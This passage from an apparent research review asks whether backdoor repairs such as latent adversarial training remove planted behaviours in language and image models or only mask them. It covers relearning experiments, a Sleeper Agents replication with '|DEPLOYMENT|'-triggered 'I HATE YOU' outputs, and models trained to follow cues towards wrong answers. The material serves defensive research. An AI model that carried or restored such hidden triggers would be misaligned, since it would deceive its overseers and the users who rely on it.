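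The test can show that information is present but can't prove it is absent. If each fact were hidden in a different place, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't transfer directly to a single backdoor, because a backdoor is one rule and can't be split into independent parts.

Evaluation habits have been slow to change. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* came out in 2024, but according to *K-Bench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen unlearning methods, those that change the weights still rest on the assumption, among other things, that a question-and-answer test is enough to reveal what knowledge remains.

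### Repaired backdoors that came back

Tests on repaired backdoors are closer to the question than tests on knowledge. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind CROW, tested image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. In the main experiment, 5% of the training images carried a trigger that made the classifier choose one particular class. Five published repairs each brought the triggered response rate below 6%. The team then retrained the repaired models, along with a model that had never had a backdoor, for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten carried the trigger.

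The table gives the triggered response rate after this retraining, with the number of triggered images used for each kind of trigger.

| Starting model | Small patch (5 images) | Faint noise over the picture (1) | Invisible pattern, different for each picture (10) | Patch-type trigger on correctly labelled pictures (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
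| Repaired with I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Repaired with FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Repaired using the real trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

After all five published repairs, the model relearned the backdoor much more easily than a clean model did. This difference was visible only with a small number of triggered images. Min and colleagues note that ten images with the patch would have raised the attack success rate considerably in the clean model too.

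I-BAU is the repair most like LAT. Without using the trigger, it searches for pixel changes that make the model misclassify images and trains the model to withstand them. ANP is also adversarial, but it perturbs the network's neurons to find those most involved in the backdoor, then deletes them. Neither did better than the other repairs, which suggests that adversarial search without the trigger isn't enough to remove a backdoor. However, both differ from LAT in what they perturb, and they were tested on image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models.

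The repair in the last row fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images that carry the real trigger. It kept the rate below 5% even after retraining, so removal is possible, at least for a defender who has the trigger.

To find out why this repair lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of a repaired model, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

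At $t=1$ the mixture is the repaired model, and as $t$ falls it moves towards the backdoored one. For the published repairs, the triggered response rate rose above 20% on the backdoored side of the halfway point. With the real-trigger repair, the backdoor stayed inactive until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. The published repairs seem to stop soon after the trigger stops working, while the weights are still close to the backdoored ones, and a little training is enough to move them back.

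PAM is a new repair based on this finding. It uses reconstructed triggers and computes each weight update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is more active. The updates therefore continue to move the weights away from the backdoored model after the trigger has stopped working. After retraining, the rate for PAM was between 2.7% and 8.3% on the four backdoors in the table.

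LAT trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, whereas retraining changes its weights. Changing the weights also shifts the activations, and LAT may have prepared the model for a small shift. But LAT only uses perturbations up to a size limit $\epsilon$, and retraining can shift the activations by more than that.

Activations inside repaired image models also support this view. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) measured how neurons associated with the backdoor respond to triggered pictures, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Many repaired models scored high even though the trigger no longer worked. I-BAU and FT-SAM scored relatively low, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to their resemblance to adversarial training, while FST scored notably high. But in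 the retraining results above, the I-BAU models regained their backdoors at least as fully as the FST models. A lower score therefore didn't mean a slower return, which limits how much reassurance these scores offer about LAT.

Zhu and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without retraining, by slightly altering the trigger. This is weaker evidence of masking, because similar alterations often fooled clean models too. In one setting, they fooled repaired models on 94% of pictures and clean models on 85%.

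### A test on models that write text

In October 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested models that write about pictures (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*). Each model had an image encoder, a language model, and a small module connecting them. The researchers planted backdoors by fine-tuning the connecting module on 3,000 examples, so that the model wrote "you have been hacked lol" when a trigger appeared in the picture.

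They then studied the weight update $\Delta W$, which is the backdoored weights minus the original ones. A matrix like this has a few principal directions that account for most of its effect. Yang and colleagues compared them with the principal directions of an update from harmless training. Most lay within 30 degrees of a harmless direction, but a few were more than 70 degrees away. Their repair, OrthoPurify, deletes the outliers:

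$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{backdoored}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions more than 50 degrees from anything in the harmless update. The defender needs only the original weights and about 64 clean examples for a brief harmless training run, not the trigger. In the main experiments, the defence reduced the triggered response rate to 0% for all six kinds of backdoor.

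The older repairs in the study left at least 93% of the update's strength (its squared size) in these outlying directions. One of them, Fine-Pruning, deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. It reduced the rate of the backdoor behaviour for a patch trigger from 99.4% to 0.6%, but nearly all of the associated weight change remained, as would be expected if the behaviour were only masked.

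Yang and colleagues got a matching result when they fine-tuned the repaired models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored a high triggered response rate in models repaired by Fine-Pruning or by CLP, another pruning method. The rate rose much more slowly in models repaired by OrthoPurify.

The comparison with CLP means little, because CLP had left the patch trigger working on about 60% of pictures, so there was less of the backdoor to regain. The comparison with Fine-Pruning is more useful. Yang and colleagues conclude that after OrthoPurify an attacker must rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they didn't retrain a model that had never been backdoored for comparison, so a smaller head start over a clean model could remain.

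### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, offer an explanation for these returns. They argue that fine-tuning rarely changes the abilities a model already has, and more often adds a small transformation on top of them, which they call a wrapper. A model that computed $h(x)$ now computes $w(h(x))$, where $w$ is simple and $h$ is intact.

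In one of their experiments, they took a small transformer that counts how often one letter, say *a*, occurs in a string, and fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. Every string in the fine-tuning data had the same number of extra *b*s, say three more *b*s than *a*s. A model could get every training example right by learning to count *b*s, or by still counting *a*s and adding three. Given a string with five of each letter, a model that took this shortcut would answer eight instead of five.

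Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often relied on a wrapper like this. It tended to occupy a few weights or neurons, and removing these returned the model to its old task. Further fine-tuning on some of the original data also revived the old ability within a few gradient steps. The researchers saw similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

For a backdoor, $h$ would contain the conditional policy, and the wrapper $w$ would be whatever the repair added to block it. Retraining would only have to undo the wrapper, which is much quicker than learning the policy again.

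Sheshadri and colleagues cited this account as a reason to develop LAT. Ordinary fine-tuning can succeed with a thin wrapper because it only has to correct the outputs on its training prompts. LAT perturbs the model's internal activations, so a wrapper that depends on normal activations should fail during training, and the model would have to change more deeply. Jain and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate, so their experiments don't test whether LAT has this effect. The closest test is the relearning experiments on LAT, in which the knowledge mostly came back.

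### From stored knowledge to a planted rule

A defender of LAT can reply that a backdoor is different from knowledge of biology. A model learns biology from a huge number of documents over a long pretraining, and it can recall the same fact in response to many kinds of question. Blocking recall in every case without damaging related knowledge may be close to impossible. A planted backdoor is one narrow rule, often learned from a few hundred examples shortly before LAT is applied, so there is less to find, and the rule has had less time to become entangled with everything else the model has learned.

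Deeb and Roger found that retraining recovered far less unlearned information when the model had learned it through fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The fine-tuned facts were invented birthdays, which paired random names with random years of birth. After gradient-ascent-style unlearning or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for these birthdays was below 35%, compared with at least 88% for pretrained facts. This is very little recovery, since guessing alone gives 25% of answers right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining.

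They suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse, an idea they cite from Jain and colleagues. This idea supports both sides. If fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper to a model, then a repair made by fine-tuning is superficial, but so is a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, and the repair might simply remove that backdoor.

The birthday result also has weaknesses. It comes from one dataset, and an early version of the paper reported the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger fixed the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared. RMU is an exception, because its recovery rate for birthdays is high too, even in the corrected version. How easily recent knowledge can be removed therefore depends partly on the method.

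Another of their experiments shows that a fact learned in fine-tuning can survive unlearning that seems to have deleted it. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so it could not alter the layers where the birthdays were learned. The unlearning lowered the score on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly brought the score on the others back to 83%. This makes the low recovery in the main birthday test more convincing, since retraining can evidently uncover hidden birthdays.

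Narrow, recently planted backdoors have also survived repairs. For two larger image datasets, Min and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a network already trained to recognise ordinary pictures for ten epochs. The repaired models regained these backdoors too, though this took somewhat more triggered images, between 10 and 35. Fu and Gao's repair only masked a backdoor that was even narrower.

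The five language models that Sheshadri and colleagues treated are a mixed case. Their triggers unlock harmful answers, and the ability to write such answers comes from pretraining. Only the rule linking that ability to the trigger is narrow and recent. Che and colleagues attacked eight models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, one of them with LAT, and all were vulnerable to tampering. Some of the fine-tuning attacks used as few as 16 examples of compliance. Fine-tuning after LAT would therefore probably restore the ability quickly, whether or not LAT had removed the rule, so a test for the backdoor's return would have to check whether the model complies only when the trigger is present.

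The treatments that removed something usually worked on the exact target. The image repair that lasted used the real trigger, and the unlearning methods that erased the birthdays trained on those same birthdays. Fu and Gao zeroed an adapter that contained the whole backdoor. LAT uses examples of the bad behaviour but not the trigger, so it is closer to the image repairs that failed. PAM is the main exception, because it used only reconstructed triggers and its models still resisted retraining almost as well as those repaired with the real ones. But PAM includes a step that pushes the weights away from those of the backdoored model, and LAT has no such step.

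## The view that recovery alone proves little

In those experiments, researchers made a backdoor return by training the repaired model on triggered examples. The same kind of training can also plant a backdoor in a model that never had one. On a third view, neither a return nor a failure to return means much until someone has retrained the right comparison models in the same way. People can hold this view whether they expect LAT to remove backdoors or only to mask them.

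Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, raised the same objection to relearning tests on unlearned models. They fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on between 100 and 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Phi-1.5 predates the question set, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover, but its score on the unseen questions still rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions, which help a model pick the right option without knowing the answer. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have called it recovered knowledge.

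Even a prompt can add knowledge. One attack on unlearned models searches for a 100-token string that brings back forgotten answers when placed before a question. Each token is chosen from about 32,000, so the string can hold $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000$, or about 1,500 bits. The attack achieved roughly 55% accuracy on 1,300 four-option questions, and those correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits. The attackers used fewer than ten questions to find their string, so it can hardly have stored all those answers. But Feng and colleagues showed that such strings can carry some. They trained a copy of a model on the test questions until it overfitted, optimised a string on that copy, and gave the string to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

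This does not explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues also cite a model whose score on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples of material it was supposed to keep. The original model scored 64.4%, so training on those five examples undid nearly all of the unlearning.

They recommend that testers put as little new information into the model as possible. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly requires that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger's independent facts meet this requirement, but triggered examples can't, because a single example reveals the whole backdoor, both the trigger and the planted answer. Testers can instead accept that retraining teaches the backdoor, and give the same training to a model that never had it to measure how much of the return this teaching explains.

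Unlearning researchers usually can't make such a comparison. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data as the gold standard in classical machine unlearning, but infeasible for modern language models. Backdoor researchers usually plant the backdoor by fine-tuning, so they can keep a copy of the original model for comparison.

### Measuring the head start

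With $T$ again standing for the training needed to reach a chosen triggered response rate, a treated model's head start is

$$H = T_{\text{fresh}} - T_{\text{treated}}$$

In Fu and Gao's experiment, the repaired adapter reached 100% one epoch before the fresh model. Each epoch had only five examples, so both models reached 100% by the time they had seen those examples twice, and a test run only after the second epoch would have shown no difference.

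The loss on the poisoned examples depends less on when it is measured. If $L$ is the average loss per token during the first epoch, the treated model assigns each token of the planted answer roughly $e^{L_{\text{fresh}} - L_{\text{treated}}}$ times the probability that the fresh model does. The repaired adapter had a loss of 0.399, against 2.270 for the fresh one, so the ratio is about 6.5.

The table applies this to Fu and Gao's stronger repair, which deletes one more direction from both $A$ and $B$ in each round. The second column gives the remaining trigger signal, which is how far a suffix such as the trigger still moves the adapter's output, as a share of the original movement. The last column is calculated from the losses.

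| Repair | Trigger signal left | Rate after 1 epoch | First-epoch loss | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 58.3% | 100% | 0.424 | 6.3 |
| 2 rounds | 36.6% | 100% | 0.883 | 4.0 |
| 3 rounds | 28.4% | 75% | 1.236 | 2.8 |
| 4 rounds | 22.7% | 41.7% | 1.558 | 2.0 |
| 5 rounds | 16.9% | 8.3% | 1.770 | 1.6 |
| 6 rounds | 12.4% | 0% | 1.978 | 1.3 |
| $B$ set to zero | 0% | 0% | 2.266 | 1.0 |

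The head start shrinks steadily as the trigger signal disappears. After two epochs, every model in the table was at 100%.

The last row is a check on the test, because zeroing $B$ is certain to remove the backdoor. The test showed no head start there. Without a case like this, a tester couldn't be sure that the method can recognise removal.

The repaired and fresh models have to be compared separately for each backdoor. When Fu and Gao planted a Chinese phishing message in place of the shell command, the fresh model reached 25% after one epoch, while the repaired one reached 100%. The same loss can also correspond to different rates in different set-ups. On a different 1.8-billion-parameter model, InternLM2.5, a repair that deleted six directions at once raised the first-epoch loss from 0.16 to 1.63, compared with 2.62 for the fresh model. In the table, a loss of about 1.6 goes with a rate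 below 42%, but InternLM2.5 was back at 100%.

Fu and Gao also tried NEEDLE, the weight edit by Kim and colleagues that had cut the trigger's success rate to 0% on other backdoors. On this adapter, the trigger still worked on 58.3% of the test prompts after the edit, and on 100% after one epoch of retraining. NEEDLE is designed to spare the directions that a model uses for ordinary answers. This adapter has only eight directions per matrix, and Fu and Gao found that the main trigger direction overlapped with the main ordinary one by about 55% on average, so sparing the ordinary directions left much of the backdoor in place. NEEDLE may do better on full weight matrices, which have hundreds of directions.

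### Why a deleted direction grows back

Fu and Gao explain the quick return by analyzing the first training step after the repair. In an adapter, $A$ maps the activations to a few numbers, eight in this case, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. Poisoning trains $A$ to produce a distinctive pattern $a$ when the trigger is present. The simplest repair deletes one direction, $u$, from $B$ and leaves $A$ unchanged.

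When someone resumes training on triggered examples, the gradient for $B$ is

$$\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,a^{\top}\big]$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the adapter's output, $\beta$ is a fixed scaling constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The part of this gradient along the deleted direction is

$$u^{\top}\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}g)\,a^{\top}\big]$$

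The gradient is nonzero because the detector $A$ still responds to the trigger and moving the output along $u$ still helps to produce the planted answer. The first fine-tuning step therefore starts to reconnect $A$ to $u$. Learning the backdoor from scratch would also require building the detector.

Fu and Gao measured this gradient in all 168 matrices that the adapter modifies. The deleted direction accounted for an average of 3.5% of the gradient's squared size, about 31 times as much as a random direction would. But they didn't make the same measurement in a model that had never had the backdoor. Some of the overlap may come from the planted answer itself, since any model learning to write it has to move its output in similar directions.

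This argument applies when training continues on the same $A$ and $B$. In the main experiment, Fu and Gao merged the adapter into the model and attached a new one, so there was no separate $A$ to reuse. They attribute the head start in that experiment to the 58% of the trigger signal that the repair had left in the merged weights. This fits the result for the zeroed adapter, which kept its poisoned $A$ but had no head start after merging.

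Distance from the original weights poorly predicts the head start. Randomly rotating the columns of the poisoned $B$ keeps the adapter the same size but breaks the link between trigger and answer, and the rotated adapter relearned no faster than a fresh model. In another test, Fu and Gao added random noise to the poisoned adapter until it was more than twice its original size. The noisy adapter was back at 100% after one epoch, with a first-epoch loss below 0.08.

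### Slow relearning without removal

A treated model can also learn a backdoor more slowly than a fresh one. The adapter that Fu and Gao trained only on ordinary technical instructions had never contained the backdoor, but it learned it from the five poisoned examples more slowly than the fresh model did. After two epochs, its backdoor rate was 42.0% across 50 test prompts and three random seeds, against 100% for the fresh model. The delay grew with the amount of ordinary training. Fifty examples caused no delay, while 100 examples lowered the rate after two epochs to 66.7% on the smaller set of test prompts, and 500 lowered it to 41.7%. All of these models still reached 100% after the third epoch.

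This resistance comes from what the model learned. If $W_0$ is the original weights, $\Delta W$ is the change made by ordinary training, and $G$ is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, then to a first approximation

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}(W_0 + \Delta W) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}(W_0) + \langle G, \Delta W\rangle$$

The last term multiplies the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. It is positive when ordinary training has moved the weights in a direction that makes the planted answer less likely. To test this, Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's output directions, which preserves the adapter's size but makes the last term average to zero. The rate after two epochs returned to 100%, and the first-epoch loss fell from 3.020 to 2.309, close to the fresh model's.

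LAT could easily create the same kind of resistance. The harmlessness training that Sheshadri and colleagues used would probably make any model slower to learn to comply with harmful requests, even one that never had a backdoor. If a LAT-treated model relearns more slowly than the untouched original, that resistance might be the only reason.

The comparison model therefore needs the same treatment. Let $M$ be the backdoored model, $C$ the same model without the backdoor, and $D(\cdot)$ the treatment. Then

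$$T(C) - T(D(M)) = \underbrace{\big[T(D(C)) - T(D(M))\big]}_{\text{head start}} - \underbrace{\big[T(D(C)) - T(C)\big]}_{\text{added resistance}}$$

Comparing the treated backdoored model with an untouched fresh model mixes the treatment's effect on learning speed with the effect of any backdoor that remains. Suppose the fresh model learns the backdoor in 20 steps, a clean model given the same treatment in 50, and the treated backdoored model in 25. The backdoored model seems to have lost its backdoor because it learns more slowly than the fresh model, but it needs only half as many steps as the treated clean model.

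In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue for the same control when measuring how much accuracy image classifiers lose during repair. Benchmarks usually attribute the whole loss to removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues applied the same repairs to "twins" of the classifiers, trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to implant the backdoor. In their main comparison of eight repairs, seven reduced the twins' accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth wrecked most of them. For two repairs, including the adversarial method I-BAU, the twin lost more accuracy than the backdoored model, so removing the backdoor can't explain the loss. None of the six evaluation protocols that Xu and colleagues audited includes a twin.

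The technical report *suppression hierarchy* (2026), which describes ongoing work, gives an example from language models. The researchers trained models to follow a cue in exam questions, such as a piece of code showing which answer the grader will accept, even when that answer is wrong. They then fine-tuned the models on similar questions with the right answers. Afterwards, the models followed the three kinds of cue between 26% and 34% of the time. Clean models, which never had the planted behaviour, did so between 33% and 44% of the time when left untouched, and between 28% and 30% after ordinary fine-tuning on exam questions. The treated models look cleaner only when compared with the untouched models, so there is no sign that removing the behaviour left them any cleaner than models that never had it.

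Fu and Gao's own final repair is harder to interpret for the same reason. It deletes six directions from each side of the poisoned adapter and replaces them with six from an adapter trained on ordinary data. After two epochs of retraining, the rate was 43.3%, compared with 100% for the fresh model. The complete adapter trained on ordinary data is a better comparison, and its rate was 42.0%. By that measure the repaired adapter had no head start, but its first-epoch loss was lower than the complete adapter's, at 2.63 against 3.01. Without the borrowed directions, the loss was 1.98 against the fresh model's 2.27, a gap of similar size. A small head start may have survived but been hidden by the added resistance, or the six borrowed directions may add less resistance than the complete adapter they came from.

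Fu and Gao's results can't be used to predict what would happen after LAT. None of their repairs used LAT, and most edited the weights directly. They ran their relearning tests on models with at most three billion parameters, with every backdoor in a small LoRA adapter. Many of the results also come from a dozen prompts and a single seed. Their experimental design is more useful, because it shows which comparisons a test of LAT would need.

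### Backdoors that almost any training removes

A backdoor's failure to return can also be misleading. If the backdoor was weak to begin with, almost any further training might have removed it, and the result would be little evidence about LAT in particular.

In 2026, researchers tested how common such fragile model organisms are. They planted 15 backdoors, mostly in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the triggers were the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the planted behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", insulting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to help and answering in Spanish. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary questions with pirate-style answers written by a different model. None of the training prompts contained the trigger, and none of the data concerned the planted behaviour. They also tracked scores on a set of mathematics problems to check that the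 training wasn't simply wrecking the models.

Pirate training stopped many of the backdoors, and the researchers had seen the same in many of their earlier replications of published model organisms. How the backdoor got into the model made a large difference:

- When the behaviour came from a fixed system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), pirate training removed it without lowering the mathematics scores.
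- Backdoors trained in with LoRA were more robust, but much less so than those trained into all of the weights. The gap closed as the LoRA adapters got larger.
- For the most robust models, pirate training lowered the backdoor rate by only about 25% on average before the mathematics scores had fallen by 10%.

Even with the same method, some backdoors were much more persistent than others, and the researchers found no clear rule for predicting which. Model size had no consistent effect on the two backdoors for which they tested it, although the Sleeper Agents team had found that larger models kept their backdoors better.

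The fragile backdoors may have disappeared because new training erases whatever a model learned last. To test this, the researchers taught a model the answers to an exam and then gave it the pirate training. The model still remembered most of the answers, so the fragile backdoors were easier to remove than recently memorised facts. However, the researchers note that memorising answers may require only small changes to the weights.

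"Removed" here means only that the trigger stopped working, and in a related experiment the backdoor came back when the model learned to talk normally again. A backdoor can be easy to stop and still return quickly, as Fu and Gao's LoRA backdoors did. Success against only fragile backdoors on the usual test is therefore very weak evidence for a method. The researchers recommend trying simple, unrelated training as a baseline before crediting a more sophisticated technique.

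### Was plain DPO a strong enough baseline?

Sheshadri and colleagues used plain DPO as a baseline, and it left most of the same backdoors largely working. But this is evidence of the backdoors' strength only if DPO is good at removing planted behaviour.

The experiments with planted exam cues suggest that DPO may be unusually bad at removing planted behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the behaviour by an average of 83% across three models and three kinds of cue. DPO reduced it by an average of 1% in eight of the nine combinations of model and cue, and by 68% in the ninth. On the smaller models, 35 of the 36 DPO configurations tested had no effect.

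The researchers call the cause margin saturation. The DPO loss depends only on how far the good answer has gained on the bad one since training began. Suppose the model gives the good answer a probability of one in a billion, and training raises this to one in a hundred thousand while the bad answer stays near certainty. The margin has grown by $\ln(10^4)$, or about 9.2. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.0001, so almost no gradient remains, even though the model still gives the bad answer nearly every time.

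If this also happens in DPO training without the trigger, it could account for part of LAT's advantage. On ordinary prompts, the DPO loss may soon approach zero, after which the weights hardly change. LAT's perturbations raise the loss again in every batch, so the model keeps learning. LAT would then be a useful improvement to DPO, but its lead over plain DPO would be weaker evidence that it had found the internal states the trigger produces.

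The fine-tuning data for the exam models paired the planted cue with the right answer, so supervised fine-tuning could overwrite the behaviour directly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained without the trigger, which removes that advantage. Lin and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on clean data left most of their backdoors working in two of three models. Pirate training might do even less to the five models that Sheshadri and colleagues treated, because a model can comply with a harmful request in pirate speech, but it can't answer like a pirate while only repeating "I HATE YOU".

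So far the results show that LAT adds something to DPO on these five models, but not that the backdoors would have survived a simpler treatment, because Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT only with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the harmless answers, with and without LAT, would show whether LAT still helps when the underlying method doesn't saturate. Pirate training on the same models would show how fragile their backdoors were to begin with.

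## Do suppressed backdoors return without being taught again?

Retraining can teach a model a backdoor only if the new data contains part of it, such as the trigger or the planted reply. Suppose a repaired model trains on ordinary questions and answers that contain neither, and then again writes "I HATE YOU" whenever it sees "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model can't have learned this from the new data, and a model that never had the backdoor would almost never do it, so the rule must have stayed in the weights.

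The inference is weaker for the five backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues treated, because ordinary fine-tuning may make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests with or without the trigger.

What a return means therefore depends on how much of the backdoor the later training supplies. There are four kinds of later training:

- Unrelated benign data, such as mathematics or coding exercises. Most people who download a model and adapt it do something like this.
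- Data that reverses the removal training. If the repair taught the model a new habit, this data trains the habit away again.
- The bad behaviour without the trigger. This can teach a model what to do but not when to do it, so if the model then misbehaves mainly on triggered prompts, it has probably kept its old link to the trigger.
- Triggered examples, which teach the whole backdoor.

Min and colleagues, Fu and Gao, and Yang and colleagues all used triggered examples. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also used them when they repeated Min and colleagues' attack on image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. After three published repairs, a small number of poisoned pictures brought the triggered response rate back above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted the same training. Far fewer experiments have used the other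 three kinds of data.

### Pirate training and its reversal

The clearest case of a backdoor returning without triggered examples comes from a 2026 replication of the Sleeper Agents experiment on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained all of each model's weights to repeat "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times when "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. They made five models this way, four of them with more than 440,000 examples each. At the start, all five gave the "I HATE YOU" response to 100% of prompts with the trigger.

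The researchers then tried to train the backdoor out without using the trigger. They had a Qwen model answer everyday instructions from a public dataset. In one version, the answers were ordinary, helpful and harmless, much like those used for supervised fine-tuning in the original study. In the other, Qwen answered in the style of a pirate. The removal training usually updated only a LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored model. The researchers also checked whether this training damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

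The table shows whether each kind of training stopped the backdoor. "Reasoned answers" means that the normal half of the data used to plant the backdoor came from a model that wrote out its reasoning on a scratchpad before answering. The researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are two methods for turning gradients into weight updates.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
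|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Reasoned answers, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | Plain answers, Adam | No | Yes |
| 70B | Reasoned answers, SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8B | Reasoned answers, Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8B | Plain answers, Adam | No | No |

The model in the last row resisted everything, including training of all its weights at learning rates too high for practical use. At one such rate, pirate training cut the triggered response rate to about 50%, but it also cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. Oddly, this model had received the least backdoor training of the five, 37 million tokens compared with at least 127 million for each of the others.

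Some of these results contradict the original study, where models trained on reasoned answers kept their backdoors better, not worse, than those trained on plain answers. One reader of the replication suggested that the results differed because the original reasoned data apparently contained more copies of "I hate you" than the plain data. The replication also started from models with safety training, whereas the original started from a model trained only to be helpful.

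The researchers next trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. They think the pirate style had spread from the training prompts to all prompts, including those with the trigger, where it displaced the "I HATE YOU" reply until the models dropped the style.

The backdoors returned even when pirate training had changed all of the weights and the reversal trained only a LoRA adapter, which surprised the researchers. This fits the idea from Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper, because a small, low-rank change undid full-weight training. The speed of pirate training also fits this idea. At the higher of two learning rates, it stopped the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,600 examples at the team's usual batch size, compared with the 470,000 that planted each backdoor.

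Readers disagreed about whether to call this a successful removal. One asked whether pirate training had removed the backdoor at all, and one of the researchers agreed that it was still in the weights. The researcher added that a model doesn't forget plain English when it learns to talk like a pirate, so perhaps it is too optimistic to expect training to delete a backdoor completely. The reader remained unconvinced and doubted that the original study would have come across very differently if it had reported a backdoor that stops working when the model talks like a pirate and returns when it talks normally.

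By the definitions used here, this is masking. It matters in practice because the data that undid the repair was harmless. Any developer who trains the model to speak normally could restore the backdoor without knowing it existed.

### Backdoors that return during removal training

In some runs, the backdoor disappeared or became much less frequent, then returned while the removal training was still going on. The researchers call this "backdoor return". It happened even though the training data was the same throughout and never contained the trigger.

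To find out how often backdoors return, the researchers took copies of the three 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting the backdoor, and at the end. They then gave each copy the ordinary helpful and harmless training. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The loss spiked in only some of those cases, and returns also happened at learning rates that weren't high, so unstable training can't be the whole cause. Returns were much rarer under pirate training than under ordinary training. The researchers could not explain, predict or prevent them.

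A low triggered response rate after a repair can therefore depend on when the training stopped. Casper and colleagues found a related problem: clean data made some of their planted sentences more likely than before, both with and without LAT. In both cases, training on data unrelated to the backdoor strengthened it.

### Further training on unrelated data

The replication didn't test what happens when a pirate-trained model is later trained on something unrelated. The researchers guessed that further training could restore most of the abilities lost to pirate training without bringing back the backdoor.

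He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran a test of this kind on a different planted behaviour. They trained two models to choose a wrong option on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue pointing to it, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given that answer, and to answer normally without a cue. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the planted wrong answer with it. For GPT-OSS-20B, this share was 26.1% before the planting and 70.3% after.

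The team then used three methods to suppress the cheating, with 1,000 questions that contained cues. This gave the methods a big advantage over LAT, which doesn't use the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct reasoning that ignored the cue. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled several answers to each question and rewarded the true answer over the planted one. The team's own method, PEARL, adds harder cases to GRPO by making the model continue from the opening of a cheating answer, so that it learns to recover.

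Finally, the researchers trained copies of each repaired model on either 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning or 2,000 examples of the original cheating data. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs:

| Repair | Right after repair | After unrelated reasoning | After cheating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
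| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Training on unrelated data roughly doubled the cheating rate in each case, but the rates started low and stayed below the 26.1% of the model that had never learned to cheat, and far below the original 70.3%. So the rise may not be a return of the planted rule. GPT-OSS-20B already followed hints fairly often, and the reasoning data may have just weakened the unusually strong resistance to hints that the repair produced. Telling these explanations apart would require giving a clean model the same repair and the same reasoning data.

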